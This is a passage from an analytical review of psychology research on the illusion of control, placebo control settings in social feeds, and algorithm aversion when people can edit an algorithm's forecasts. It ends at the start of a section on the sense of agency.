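
Kahai and colleagues use "framing" to mean the wording of the decision problem, but researchers also use it for the way someone describes a system's accuracy. A developer can say that a forecasting algorithm is right in nine cases out of ten or wrong in one case out of ten. This wording affects what the user thinks of the algorithm, whereas the wording about crates affects which plan attracts her. Davis and Kottemann used this kind of description when they told students that the planning rule did better than 90 per cent of their peers.

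Chodzyńska and Polak's lottery shows how much stating a probability can matter. Every student could see 25 cards and knew that one would win, but some were also told in bold red text that the chance of winning was 4 per cent. This added no new information, yet these students' average belief that they would win was about 22 per cent, compared with 40 per cent among the others. The second experiment used frequencies and a picture instead of the percentage, which also reduced the overestimate without removing it.

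Some of the remaining gap may be hope, because the question was about how strongly people believed they would win, not how likely they thought it was. Even so, the lottery results suggest that a planning tool could remove some of the excess confidence, though probably not all of it, by displaying how often plans like the user's have met their targets.

Framing can also refer to the role that a designer gives the system. A screen might read "The system recommends 400 units" or "The system has set the order at 400 units". If a manager can change the number in both cases, she has the same outcome control, and only the wording presents the system as an adviser in the first case and as the decider in the second. She may still feel less responsible for the order in the second case. If the second version also prevents her from changing the number, she has less actual control, and framing alone no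 longer explains any difference in how people respond. An experiment on this kind of framing therefore has to give participants the same power to override the system in both conditions.

### Does experience correct the error?

Practice with a system may make a user too confident, though experience also gives her evidence about results, which could correct her. Davis and colleagues found that the managers in the simulated factory kept their false beliefs about what-if analysis despite having such evidence.

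Gamblers get far more practice and feedback than most software users, but the evidence on them is also discouraging. Clark and Wohl describe a study in which experienced gamblers said their thoughts aloud while playing a real slot machine or roulette. Most of what they said about the game was mistaken. Chodzyńska and Polak add that 90 per cent of the participants in this research said in a neutral setting that the game was completely random, but 70 per cent treated its results as a matter of strategy during play. So people can know that a game is random and still not apply that knowledge while playing. In another study that Clark and Wohl cite, a statistics course with extra material on gambling raised students' test scores but didn't change how much they gambled.

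None of this proves that experience strengthens the illusion of control. Ladouceur's group expected regular gamblers to show more of it than other people, but the results were inconclusive. People who already believe they can beat the game may also be more likely to keep gambling. Findings from roulette may not apply to managers, because roulette has no skill to learn and managers can learn to plan better.

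The more a user relies on a tool, the less she can learn about what it adds, so even years of experience may give her almost no evidence of whether it helps. Suppose she meets her cost target in half of all quarters, with or without the tool. If she uses it in 18 of 20 quarters, there is a 25 per cent chance that she will miss the target in both of the other two. The tool would then seem to have raised her success rate from zero to about half. If she had used it in ten of the 20 quarters, there would be only a 2 per cent chance that her success rate would be at least 50 percentage points higher with the tool.

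The order of a user's results may also matter. Clark and Wohl note that Langer and Roth found that an early run of successes could affect people's sense of control, but the experiment on success-slope effects found the highest ratings when successes became more frequent over time. A new user whose first few plans turn out well may quickly decide that she has mastered the tool, but the evidence is mixed on whether early or late successes matter more.

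The same reasoning applies to AI assistants, with some differences. Someone who uses an assistant every day gets practice at writing requests, and the fluent answers may feel like proof that she has become good at it. She can check some answers straight away, for instance by running code. She may never find out whether a market analysis or a legal summary was right, so her confidence can grow without correction. A new version can also make her past experience misleading, because it may make different mistakes from the ones she has learned to look for.

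Kahai and colleagues' results suggest the conjecture that a confident user may keep rewording a request to the same assistant when it would be better to start again from another source. Their experiment used 1990s software and can't show whether this happens. A test would have to follow new and experienced users on tasks with known answers, ask them to predict their scores, and include some tasks done without the assistant. Scores should rise along with predictions if experience brings skill, but only predictions should rise if it brings just familiarity. Showing half of the users their total scores with and without the assistant, side by side, would test whether the feedback that worked for Davis and Kottemann's planning rule also works here.

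## Choices and settings that change nothing

Researchers need equally good options to test whether choosing makes people feel in control even when the choice has no effect, and the inputs to a planning model are not equally good. Langer used a lottery among office workers, in which every ticket had the same chance of winning.

### The price of a lottery ticket

In a lottery experiment, workers each paid a dollar for a ticket showing a football player. According to Clark and Wohl, 27 workers picked their ticket from an array, and the experimenter gave each of the other 26 a ticket matching a chooser's. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy back each ticket at a price the worker named. *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) gives the average price as $8.67 for choosers and $1.96 for the others. Choosers were also twice as likely to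 refuse to sell.

The winner took the whole pot of $53, so a ticket was worth a dollar on average. If the prices reflected only people's beliefs about their chances, $8.67 would mean that choosers put their chance of winning at about 16 per cent, when it was 1.9 per cent. Few people who knew the number of tickets would have given that estimate if asked, so something other than beliefs about the odds probably raised the price.

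Choosers may have liked their tickets more because only they could pick a player they admired, or they may have feared regretting the sale of a winning ticket. Selling prices, like Langer's ticket swaps, cannot distinguish these motives from an illusion of control. Kuhberger and colleagues, quoted in *the illusion of the illusion of control*, wrote in 1995 that they had found no replications of this lottery in the social psychology and decision theory literature.

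### Seventeen experiments

In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. They had expected to find a robust effect.

In the first two studies by Klusowski and colleagues, people either picked three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and they won 20 cents if the computer drew one of their numbers. On a nine-point scale of how likely they felt they were to win, choosers averaged 5.49 and those given random numbers averaged 5.45. It made no difference whether people chose before or after the draw. In the third study, people bet part of a 50-cent bonus on a single number, and choosers and non-choosers both bet 21 cents on average. Choice also had no significant effect when the researchers then tried a roulette wheel, odds that were hard to work out, and odds that participants weren't told.

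Studies 8 and 9 replaced lotteries with chocolates that looked identical. People who chose their chocolate neither expected to enjoy it more nor actually did. An extra group of 152 people in the laboratory could pick a chocolate or receive a random one, and 69 per cent preferred the random one. Even the desire for control was therefore weak when people had nothing to base a choice on.

To test whether the measures were too insensitive to detect an effect of choice, Study 10 gave some people a choice that mattered. In one version, all six numbers had a 35 per cent chance of winning. In the other, the chances ran from 10 per cent for number one to 60 per cent for number six. Choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents in the first version, but in the second, choosers bet 25 cents and the others 20. In Study 11, which used chocolates, choice likewise raised expected enjoyment only if labels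 showed the flavours.

Study 10 does not show that bets are sensitive enough to reveal a small illusion of control. Choosers could raise their chance of winning from an average of 35 per cent to 60 per cent by picking number six, but this 25-point improvement added only five cents to the average bet. If bets rise in proportion to beliefs, an illusion of three percentage points would add little more than half a cent, which an experiment with about 200 people in each group could not detect. Klusowski and colleagues reply that the differences in the earlier studies pointed in both directions, which they would not expect from a weak measure of a real effect. That is a fair point, but an effect this small could easily come out negative in some studies by chance.

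In Studies 12 to 15, the researchers asked for probabilities directly, which they had previously avoided because they thought people would just repeat the true odds. The computer hid a one-dollar bonus in one of several identical boxes. People chose a box or were given one, then said how likely it was to contain the bonus.

| Study | Boxes | True chance | Choosers' average estimate | Others' average estimate |
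| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 2 | 50% | 50.9% | 49.0% |
| 13 | 3 | 33.3% | 35.6% | 32.1% |
| 14 | 4 | 25% | 28.1% | 25.7% |
| 15 | 3 | 33.3% | 35.7% | 33.7% |

All four differences are statistically significant, but they came from a minority of participants. In each study, between 76 and 85 per cent of people correctly stated their own box's chance of winning. In Study 15, Klusowski and colleagues also asked some people whether their box was more likely, equally likely or less likely to win than the others. Five per cent of choosers and 7 per cent of the rest said "more likely", so the effect disappeared when people did not have to enter a percentage.

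### How a prior belief imitates an effect of choice

The small rises in the table look like Langer's illusion, but they could appear even if choosing changed nobody's mind. Suppose 100 people see three boxes. Eighty believe the boxes are equally likely to win. The other 20 have a hunch that the middle box will win, and give it a 50 per cent chance and the other two boxes 25 per cent each.

If everyone chooses, the 20 believers take the middle box. The average estimate people give for their own box is then

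$$0.2 \times 50 + 0.8 \times 33.3 \approx 36.7$$

If a computer assigns the boxes, only about a third of the believers get the middle one. Their estimates average (50 + 25 + 25) / 3 = 33.3 per cent, the same as everyone else's. Choosers' average estimate is therefore 3.3 points higher, close to the 3.5-point gap in Study 13, even though everyone formed their beliefs before getting a box.

A researcher can tell this belief about the middle box apart from a real illusion of control by comparing the rating that each person gives their top-rated box, whether or not it is their own. Believers rate the middle box at 50 per cent whichever box they end up with, so the average top rating should be the same for choosers and non-choosers. But if all 100 people started with equal odds, and choosing led 20 of them to raise their own box to 50 per cent, the average top rating would be higher among choosers.

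| What is going on | Own box, choosers | Own box, others | Highest-rated box, choosers | Highest-rated box, others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 people believed in one box beforehand | 36.7% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Choosing inflated 20 people's estimates | 36.7% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 33.3% |

Klusowski and colleagues made this comparison for Studies 12 to 15. The figure was never significantly higher among people who chose, and in Study 13 it was significantly lower. Klusowski and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so they registered one for Studies 16 and 17, in which some people gave their estimates before getting a box, some after choosing one and some after being given one.

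About a third of the people asked beforehand in Study 16, and a quarter in Study 17, gave the boxes unequal odds, even though the instructions said that the odds were equal. People who had chosen did not rate their favourite box higher than the other two groups did. But the original gap between choosers and non-choosers had almost disappeared. Choosers gave their own box 35.6 per cent against 34.6 for non-choosers in Study 16, and 36.2 against 35.8 in Study 17, and neither difference was significant. The two studies are good evidence that choosing does not inflate beliefs, but they left hardly any gap for prior beliefs to explain, so that explanation still rests partly on the unplanned analysis.

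Monson and colleagues repeated Study 17 with 3,064 people and left out anyone who misunderstood the task. Of the people who had chosen a box, 22.0 per cent gave unequal odds, compared with 22.2 per cent of those who had received one and 20.7 per cent of those asked beforehand. The results were about 50 times more probable if choosing a box had the same effect as receiving one than if the effects differed.

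A questionnaire on superstition was much better at predicting who would give unequal odds. It had 11 items, such as whether the number 13 is unlucky, and each extra point was associated with about 9 per cent higher odds of an uneven answer. This fits the idea that some people already hold superstitious beliefs when they see the boxes, and choice only lets them act on those beliefs. The estimates had to add up to 100 per cent, and Monson and colleagues acknowledge that this may have hinted at the right answer and held back more optimistic ones.

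By the same reasoning, a manager's confidence in the plan she chose can predate her choice. If she already trusted the plan with the larger workforce, she will pick it and rate it highly. Someone who compares her with a colleague who received a random plan will then wrongly conclude that choosing the plan made her more confident in it.

### When people have more control than they think

People have no control over a lottery, so any error they make in estimating their control must be an overestimate. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, therefore also studied situations in which people did have control, and found that people with a great deal of it underestimated it. They explain both errors by saying that people are not very good at estimating how much control they have.

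Jason Collins's blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control* describes one of the tasks, in which people clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. People tended to overestimate their control when clicks worked 0 or 15 per cent of the time, and they underestimated it when clicks worked 85 per cent of the time. They were accurate only when clicks worked every time. Imprecision alone would not predict this accuracy, because at 100 per cent every mistake has to be an underestimate. Perhaps people can easily recognise when clicks never fail.

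The data in *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control* call for some caution. Don Moore, who wrote the paper with Francesca Gino, states on its Many Co-Authors page that Gino handled all the data files and that he never had the raw data. He adds that a direct replication of the second of the three studies largely reproduced its results. The basic finding therefore has some independent support, but the other two studies still rely on the original files.

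If the finding holds for software, a manager will tend to overestimate her influence when using a tool that does almost nothing and underestimate it when using one that works well. She might then abandon a good tool too soon, whereas most of this research concerns the opposite danger.

### Settings that do nothing

Don Moore writes in a blog post, *Illusions of Control*, that the vast majority of building managers and programmers have deactivated the "close door" button in elevators, yet people keep pressing it. This is weak evidence of an illusion, though, because pressing the button takes almost no effort and makes sense for anyone who thinks there is a small chance it works.

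Controls that do nothing are easy to build in software and hard to detect. A social media user who asks to see fewer posts of some kind rarely learns whether the setting did anything. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control: Placebo effects of control settings*, studied such settings with interviews and an online experiment. People were more satisfied with their feed when it came with controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, they often held themselves responsible.

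In an earlier study, a "popularity" slider that actually just shuffled posts raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, which seemed a large effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) set out to explain it in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, but found a much smaller effect. They recruited people from a panel that represents American households, and 762 remained after they removed unusable responses. Each person browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had no setting, some had a working popularity slider, some had a placebo slider that showed a random seventh of the feed at each position, and others had a button that only swapped the first two threads.

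Hsu and colleagues compared four possible explanations for a placebo effect. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was only about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale.

| Possible reason | What it predicts | Result in the main experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People expect the setting to improve the feed | Those who use a slider feel more in control and so more satisfied | A small rise |
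| Clicking is satisfying in itself | The swap button raises satisfaction | No clear rise |
| People like having a setting available | A slider raises satisfaction even in those who leave it alone | No clear rise |
| A shuffled feed is more interesting | A shuffled feed raises satisfaction without any setting | No clear rise |

Only about 30 per cent of the people who had a slider used it. The estimated probability of feeling in control rose from 8 to 12 per cent with use of the placebo slider, and feeling in control was associated with satisfaction. Hsu and colleagues take this as support for the role of expectations, but they did not measure expectations, and people chose for themselves whether to use the slider. They also say that people who expect more from a setting are more likely to try it. The users may therefore have already differed from the rest, just as the believers in the middle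 box differed before they chose.

In follow-up experiments, 123 Twitter users browsed their own feeds, and the effects were again small. This time, people who had a slider but didn't use it did report more control, though they were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that these people meant they could have changed the feed, whereas people who used the slider meant they had changed it. A questionnaire item such as "I felt in control" does not distinguish these two meanings.

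The earlier slider may also have been less of a placebo than it seemed. Vaccaro's participants saw ten posts at a time, so moving the slider gave them new posts to read, even though it only shuffled them. Hsu's participants could get more posts by scrolling. If this explains the difference, much of the original effect came from a real benefit, and the people who credited the slider were partly right.

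Even a weak placebo can do harm if it changes what people do. Hsu and colleagues cite research in which people who had finer control over who saw their information chose to reveal more of it. They also describe Facebook users who thought that turning off personalised ads would stop the company from tracking them. In cases like these the setting has some effect, but less than people believe, and they lose privacy rather than a few cents as a result.

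Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) tested designs for the TikTok feed in *Am I in Control?* and found that really altering a feed can affect people's sense of agency. Participants preferred the design that divided the feed into pages, but its measured effects were subtler than those of the alternatives.

### Why building a model is different

The experiments on boxes and lotteries undermine the claim that choosing among identical options makes people think they are more likely to succeed, but they give little evidence about Langer's other cues. Klusowski and colleagues suggest that competition, familiarity and active involvement might still cause an illusion, and Monson and colleagues point out that their task took a single choice and almost no effort. A manager who spends three hours building a model is in a very different position from their participants.

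Evidence that early success can also create the illusion has held up somewhat better. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two later studies of Langer and Roth's finding that early wins make people think they can predict chance events. It classes one as successful, with a smaller effect than expected, and the other as mixed.

Choices in a planning model also usually affect the result. When the manager picks the best of ten plans, she is more like the people in Study 10 who could pick a number with a 60 per cent chance of winning and were right to bet more. Her extra confidence is an illusion only to the extent that it exceeds the real improvement, and none of the experiments with identical options measured that excess.

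A closer test, based on the placebo slider, would add a few input fields that the model ignores and compare people who fill them in with people who never see them. Both groups would get equally good plans, so any extra confidence from filling in the fields would be unwarranted. Researchers would also have to ask everyone beforehand how well they expected to do, and require one group to fill in the fields. If the fields were optional, the people who trust the model most might type the most, and their confidence would look like a result of the typing.

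## The power to change an algorithm's output and the willingness to rely on it

Users have control when they can edit a recommended order, whether or not their edits lower the cost, but not when they fill in a field that the model ignores. The question is whether being able to edit the output makes people more willing to rely on an algorithm, including one that forecasts better than they do.

A manager could want the power to change an algorithm's recommended order so that she can correct mistakes, for instance if she has heard that a large customer is about to leave. She may also want the order to be her own decision, since she will have to explain it to her boss. Or she may just want a say, whether or not it improves the order. If she wants to correct mistakes, she should mind a limit of ten units on her edits much more than a limit of 100, but ten units may be enough if she just wants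 a say.

### Forecasts that people can edit

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts. In earlier experiments, they had found that most people chose an algorithm if they knew nothing about its performance. People who had seen it make mistakes were much more likely to prefer human forecasts, even if they had also seen the algorithm do better. This is a serious obstacle, because few things worth forecasting are fully predictable, so even the best algorithm will make visible mistakes. (The journal version came out in 2018. An earlier draft with four studies instead of three also circulates, and Study 2 in the journal is Study 3 in the draft.)

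In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model used the same facts, and the researchers told everyone that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants had to decide beforehand whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for the whole task. Only 32 per cent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76 per cent of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73 per cent of those who could overrule any 10 of the 20 forecasts.

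Some increase in the share of people who choose the model is unsurprising when they can edit its forecasts, even if nobody cares about control for its own sake. The editable model offers everything the fixed one does, since a person can leave every forecast alone, and it also lets them make changes. The more important question is how the share changes when the permitted edits become very small.

Study 2 tested, with 816 people online, whether people were more willing to use a model if they could change its forecasts. When they could not change the forecasts, 47 per cent chose the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71, 71 and 68 per cent chose it, respectively.

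With a limit of 2 percentiles, someone who made the largest possible edit in the right direction every time would only have reduced the model's average error from 17.5 percentiles to 15.5. The bonus was 50 cents for an average error of up to 5 percentiles and fell by 10 cents for each further 5, so participants would have earned 20 cents with either error. Few participants probably worked this out, but the prospect of correcting mistakes seems unlikely to have persuaded so many people to choose the model.

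Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecasts, but not necessarily more of it. The evidence that they didn't need more is less precise than the similar percentages suggest. With about 200 people in each group, the results are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 12 percentage points when the limit increases from 2 to 10 percentiles. The researchers also note that a limit of 1 or 20 percentiles might have produced a different result.

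On average, people used only part of their allowance, moving forecasts by 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10, by 2.6 when it was 5 and by 1.3 when it was 2. People who wanted to correct a forecast by 5 percentiles would have edited up to the smaller limits. Instead, they seem to have treated the limit as a hint about how large an edit should be, though the averages could also come from a mixture of people who edited to the limit and people who edited nothing.

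Choosing the model is also different from relying on it. In Study 1, people who made their own forecasts without seeing the model's ended up about 18.7 percentiles away from it. If everyone in Study 2 who rejected the model was equally far away, the average distance with no editing allowed, when 53 per cent rejected it, would be 0.53 × 18.7, or about 9.9 percentiles. With edits limited to 10 percentiles, fewer people reject the model, but the others move its forecasts by 5, so the average would still be about 9.0. With a limit of 2, it would fall to about 6.9. The actual results followed this pattern. The groups with limits of 5 and 2 stayed significantly closer to the model than the group that could not edit, but the group with a limit of 10 did not. A generous limit therefore leads more people to choose the model without bringing forecasts much closer to the model's.

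### After people have seen the mistakes

In Studies 1 and 2, people chose a forecasting method before they had used the model. In Study 3, Dietvorst and colleagues had 818 people make ten forecasts, learn their average error and earnings, and then choose a method for ten more. In the first round, half had to accept the model's forecasts, while the others could edit them, either by up to 10 percentiles or as much as they liked.

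The people who could edit were more satisfied with the procedure but not significantly more confident that it had worked well. The limit on their edits made no significant difference to their satisfaction. The confidence result bears on claims about an illusion of control, because the power to edit could have made people overconfident. Dietvorst and colleagues also found no notable differences in confidence between the groups in Studies 1 and 2. People seem to have liked having a say without expecting it to improve their results much.

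For the second round, people could choose the model alone, their own judgment alone or the model with edits. Over 80 per cent of each group chose to use the model in some way, so seeing its mistakes did not stop most people from using it. Of those who could edit in the first round, 30 per cent chose the model alone, compared with 12 per cent of those who could not. Being able to edit the model's output apparently made people more willing to use it later without edits.

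Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people who could edit came to think more highly of the model relative to themselves. They also mention a simpler explanation, that people who had to accept the model's forecasts made none of their own and so got no feedback about their own ability. Someone who has never tried to predict a stranger's test score can easily believe she would be good at it. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask everyone to make forecasts in the first round and tell them how they did, but let only some edit the model.

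In another experiment in the same paper, the effect also appeared with human forecasters. Some of the 2,014 participants could use an algorithm's forecasts, and others could use another person's forecasts with the same stated average error. Being able to edit the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose to use them from 46 to 69 per cent for the algorithm and from 21 to 41 per cent for the other person. People may therefore dislike committing themselves to any forecasts, whether from a person or an algorithm.

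### Does the result hold up?

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with a different task. Their 280 participants used the weather, the time and the type of day to predict how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. The model's predictions were off by about 80 bicycles on average, compared with an average demand of 190. Of the participants who could not change the model's predictions, 51.1 per cent chose to use it, compared with 73.9 per cent of those who could change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles.

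| Experiment | Whose forecasts people could use | Chose them without edits | Chose them with limited edits | Rise in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dietvorst, Study 1 | Model | 32% | 73% and 76% | 41 and 44 |
| Dietvorst, Study 2 | Model | 47% | 68% to 71% | 21 to 24 |
| Dietvorst, supplementary study | Model | 46% | 69% | 23 |
| Dietvorst, supplementary study | Another person | 21% | 41% | 20 |
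| Bohlen | Model | 51% | 74% | 23 |

Apart from the first laboratory study, every rise is between 20 and 24 points. This agreement is partly luck, because Bohlen and colleagues had so few people in each group that their result is compatible with a true rise of about 9 to 37 points. They also tested only one limit on edits, 50 bicycles, which is a large correction for a model that is off by 80. Their experiment therefore supports the finding that people like being able to edit, but not the more surprising finding that they hardly care how much they can edit.

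Bohlen and colleagues suggest that a tangible sense of control may reduce algorithm aversion more than an explanation of how the model works. But neither they nor Dietvorst and colleagues report asking people how much control they felt they had. The experiments show what people choose when they have outcome control, but not whether a feeling of control explains the choice.

The output in both experiments was a number, so edits were easy to limit. If a language model drafts a market analysis, a user can rewrite all of it, and "change it by up to 10 per cent" means very little. An experiment could instead compare people who must submit the draft unchanged or write their own with people who may alter two sentences of the draft. Many people might well reject the unchangeable draft simply because it doesn't sound like them, a reason for wanting edits that hardly applies to bicycle forecasts.

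### Changing the method instead of the result

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) compared outcome control, such as editing a forecast, with process control, which is influence over how the system produces the forecast. They repeated the editing experiment on two websites for paid online tasks, and they let some participants choose the input factors or the algorithm used to train the model.

Their results only partly confirmed that outcome control reduces algorithm aversion, and they stress how difficult it was to reproduce the earlier work. This is a reason not to treat the 23 points in the table as a constant. Process control helped when people chose the training algorithm, but not when they changed the inputs. Combining outcome and process control reduced aversion no more than having only one of them. In a workshop version, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion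 in Human-AI Collaboration*, they conclude that involving users does not always make them rely more on the model.

If people valued control because it let them correct mistakes, they should prefer having both kinds to having one, since a better algorithm improves all the forecasts and editing can then fix any that still look wrong. The lack of any extra effect from having both fits better with a wish to have some say, which either kind of control satisfies. But there may also have been little room for acceptance to rise. If about three quarters of people accept the model once they can edit it, as in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the remaining quarter may be people who would reject it on any terms.

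It is less clear why choosing the algorithm worked and changing the inputs did not. One possibility is that choosing an algorithm feels like choosing an adviser, and people stand by an adviser they have picked. This explanation would not require an illusion of control, because people can feel committed to their choice without expecting it to perform better.

Process control may also be more useful to professionals than to participants in an online experiment. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) covers research finding that letting users of business forecasting software choose the model and its settings can increase their satisfaction and reduce the number of changes they make to the forecasts. Users don't always pick the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst ones. A manager who rules out a model that predicted last year's holiday season badly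 has improved her forecasts, so her sense of control is accurate. She also has less reason to edit the results, which helps if her edits tend to make forecasts worse.

### Other reasons for avoiding an algorithm

Control is only one explanation for algorithm aversion. Burton, Stein and Jensen (2020), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making*, grouped the causes and remedies proposed in 61 articles from 1950 to 2018 into five themes. One theme, decision autonomy, covers users' control over the decision. The others are people's expectations and expertise, their incentives to use the algorithm, the fit between its reasoning and theirs (cognitive compatibility), and conflicting ideas of what makes a decision rational (divergent rationalities). This grouping does not show which cause matters most, and Burton and colleagues note that the themes depend on one another.

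In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes. Their remedy is to emphasise that the algorithm can learn, which gives the user no control over it. The same assumption could explain some of the appeal of editing an algorithm's output. A manager who believes that the algorithm will repeat the same mistake every December has a good reason to want to step in, but she may not care if she believes that it will have learned by next year.

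An experiment could combine the two remedies by telling half of the participants that the model learns and letting half of each group edit its forecasts. If being able to edit had much less effect on willingness to rely on the model among people who thought it would learn, then people probably want to edit to protect themselves against repeated mistakes. The popularity of the 2-percentile limit counts against this explanation, since such small edits give very little protection.

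### How much a say is worth

Participants in the editing experiments usually compared a model with their own judgment, which people can prefer without disliking machines. Comparing an algorithm with a human expert is a better test of whether people are averse to machines.

In three experiments published in 2023, researchers based in the Netherlands asked 1,192 people in Britain to imagine that an algorithm or a human expert was choosing an investment or a romantic date for them. The scenarios varied whether the expected benefit was high or low and whether people had the final say. Having the final say raised people's acceptance of the decision by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. Whether an algorithm or an expert decided made a significant difference in only two of six comparisons, and both differences were small. The final say generally mattered as much with an expert as with an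 algorithm. An effect appeared to depend on who decided in only one of 18 tests, which is about what chance alone would produce.

In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, the same group (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) described an algorithm and an expert side by side and varied how much benefit and control each one offered. In the first experiment, the benefit was an investment return of 3 or 21 per cent. The second used the same returns, but participants had a real pound to invest. The third was about dating, and the benefit was a match that was 75 or 95 per cent accurate. People rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The three samples add up to 631 people, although the abstract gives 841. The difference of 210 is the size of one more sample, so an experiment may have been left out of the paper.

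The table shows how much of the variation in preferences each feature explained. In each cell, the first figure is for when the algorithm offered the feature and the second is for when the expert did.

| Decision | Explained by the benefit | Explained by the final say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined investment | 25.5% and 20.1% | 1.4% and 2.0% |
| Investment with a real pound | 24.8% and 21.4% | 0.5% and 0.0% (not significant) |
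| Imagined date | 10.1% and 7.5% | 14.8% and 13.3% |

People in the two investment experiments showed no general preference for the expert. In the dating experiment, people leaned slightly towards the expert, with an average of 3.5 on a scale whose midpoint is 4.

The benefit might seem to matter far more than control in investing, but this depends on the values that the researchers picked. A return of 21 per cent instead of 3 is an enormous difference, and a choice between 9 and 11 per cent would have made the benefit look much less important. The averages allow a fairer comparison. In the imagined investment, giving people the final say over the algorithm moved their preference towards it by 0.50 points, while raising its return by 18 percentage points moved it by 2.40. In the dating experiment, the final say was worth 1.70 points and 20 percentage points of accuracy were worth 1.30. If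 preferences rise evenly with the benefit, the final say was worth this many percentage points of return and of accuracy:

$$\frac{0.50}{2.40} \times 18 \approx 3.8 \qquad\qquad \frac{1.70}{1.30} \times 20 \approx 26$$

An investor would give up about 4 points of return to keep the final say, and someone looking for a date would give up about 26 points of accuracy. The second figure is rough because it lies outside the range that people saw. Even so, the effect of control on preferences was more than three times as large in dating as in investing.

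The result with the real pound is hard to explain with any simple account of the desire for control. Dietvorst and colleagues also used real money, and in their study the power to edit the algorithm's forecasts had a large effect. One difference is that the people predicting test scores could rely on their own forecasts instead, whereas the investors had to let somebody else choose the investment. The investors' control was a button to cancel a trade that lasted about a minute. Hardly anyone has an opinion about where a share price will go in the next minute, so the button was of little use. People do have opinions about whom they want to date, and many probably think they can tell when a forecast about a student is wrong.

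On this reading, people want a say when they think they have something to contribute. This would also explain why a tiny edit can be enough, since it lets people register their opinion. The idea is still a conjecture, because none of these experiments measured how much people thought they could contribute. A researcher could test it by giving participants the same power to edit on a topic they know well and on one they know nothing about.

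In *We and It*, a review of 118 experiments, Chugunova and Sele (2020) conclude that people seem willing to rely on algorithmic support, sometimes too much, but are averse to giving up their authority to decide altogether. They propose that much of the disagreement between studies arises because experiments differ in who has that authority. The same people may rely too much on an algorithm that advises them and be averse to one that decides for them.

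### Confidence in one's own tool

People may also reject a better method to keep control. Most people in Study 1 by Dietvorst and colleagues rejected the model when they could not edit it. They kept complete control over their forecasts, but the model would usually have earned them more. The students in the simulated factory had similar reasons to keep using what-if analysis when Davis and Kottemann offered them a planning rule with far lower costs.

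A person's confidence in her own ability can have the same effect. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) argues that an illusion of competence can keep people from relying appropriately on AI systems. This error is different from an illusion of control, though the two can easily occur together. The manager may overestimate how good she is at planning, or how much her plans affect the cost. Either belief would make a rule that takes the decision away from her seem like a bad choice.

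People often reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), members of the public and people at the United States Military Academy identified aircraft with the help of advice. The rate of rejecting correct advice was 45.1 per cent among the public and 44.4 per cent at the academy, and both groups made this error significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. But the study did not vary how much control people had, so it does not show that they rejected advice because they wanted control. The comparison of the two errors also depends on how often the advice was correct, because people can only reject correct advice when they get it.

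Both effects of control could come from the same preference. What-if analysis gives the manager more control than a fixed rule does, so she may choose it even if she knows that the rule is better. Letting her adjust the rule's answer by a few units would remove much of that difference in control. Nobody seems to have tried this with the factory task, but it would be a natural follow-up to the experiments on test scores, with total costs as the measure of success.

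The power to edit might attract people to a poor algorithm as easily as to a good one. In the main experiments by Dietvorst and Bohlen, the model was better than most participants, so nearly any increase in its use was an improvement. A company that adds an edit button to a bad forecasting tool could see the same rise in use and mistake it for evidence that the tool is good. To test this, researchers would need to offer some people a model that forecasts worse than they do, without telling them so, and see whether the power to make small edits still leads them to choose it.

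## Sense of agency when a machine does part of the work

Someone who edits a forecast can compare the machine's number with her own. When a machine adjusts her steering or an AI assistant drafts the report she signs, the two contributions are harder to compare because they form a single result. Whether that result feels like her own doing depends on her sense of agency, the experience of causing an action and its effects.

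### Where the feeling comes from

The best-known explanation of the sense of agency is the comparator model. When a person moves, her brain predicts what she will see and feel, then compares the prediction with what happens. She feels a sense of agency when the two match, and a weaker one when they don't. A driver who turns the wheel and sees the car turn at once feels that she turned it.

This can't be the whole explanation. *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) describes an experiment in which people kept still in front of a mirror while a helper's arms reached out from behind them and made a series of movements. People who heard an announcement before each movement reported some control over the helper's hands. They had given no command, so their brains had no prediction of this kind to compare with what they saw.

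A broader theory, cue integration, holds that people combine several kinds of evidence to judge whether they are in control, giving the most weight to whichever seems most reliable. One cue is timing. People report less control when an effect takes longer to follow their action. Effort and choice also matter. According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on human–agent interaction, people feel more control over actions that involve them more, and in one experiment their sense of agency was strongest when they had the most options and weakest when they had only one. Another cue is success. People may infer from reaching a goal that they were in control, which Wen, Yamashita and Asama call goal-directed inference.

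### Intentional binding

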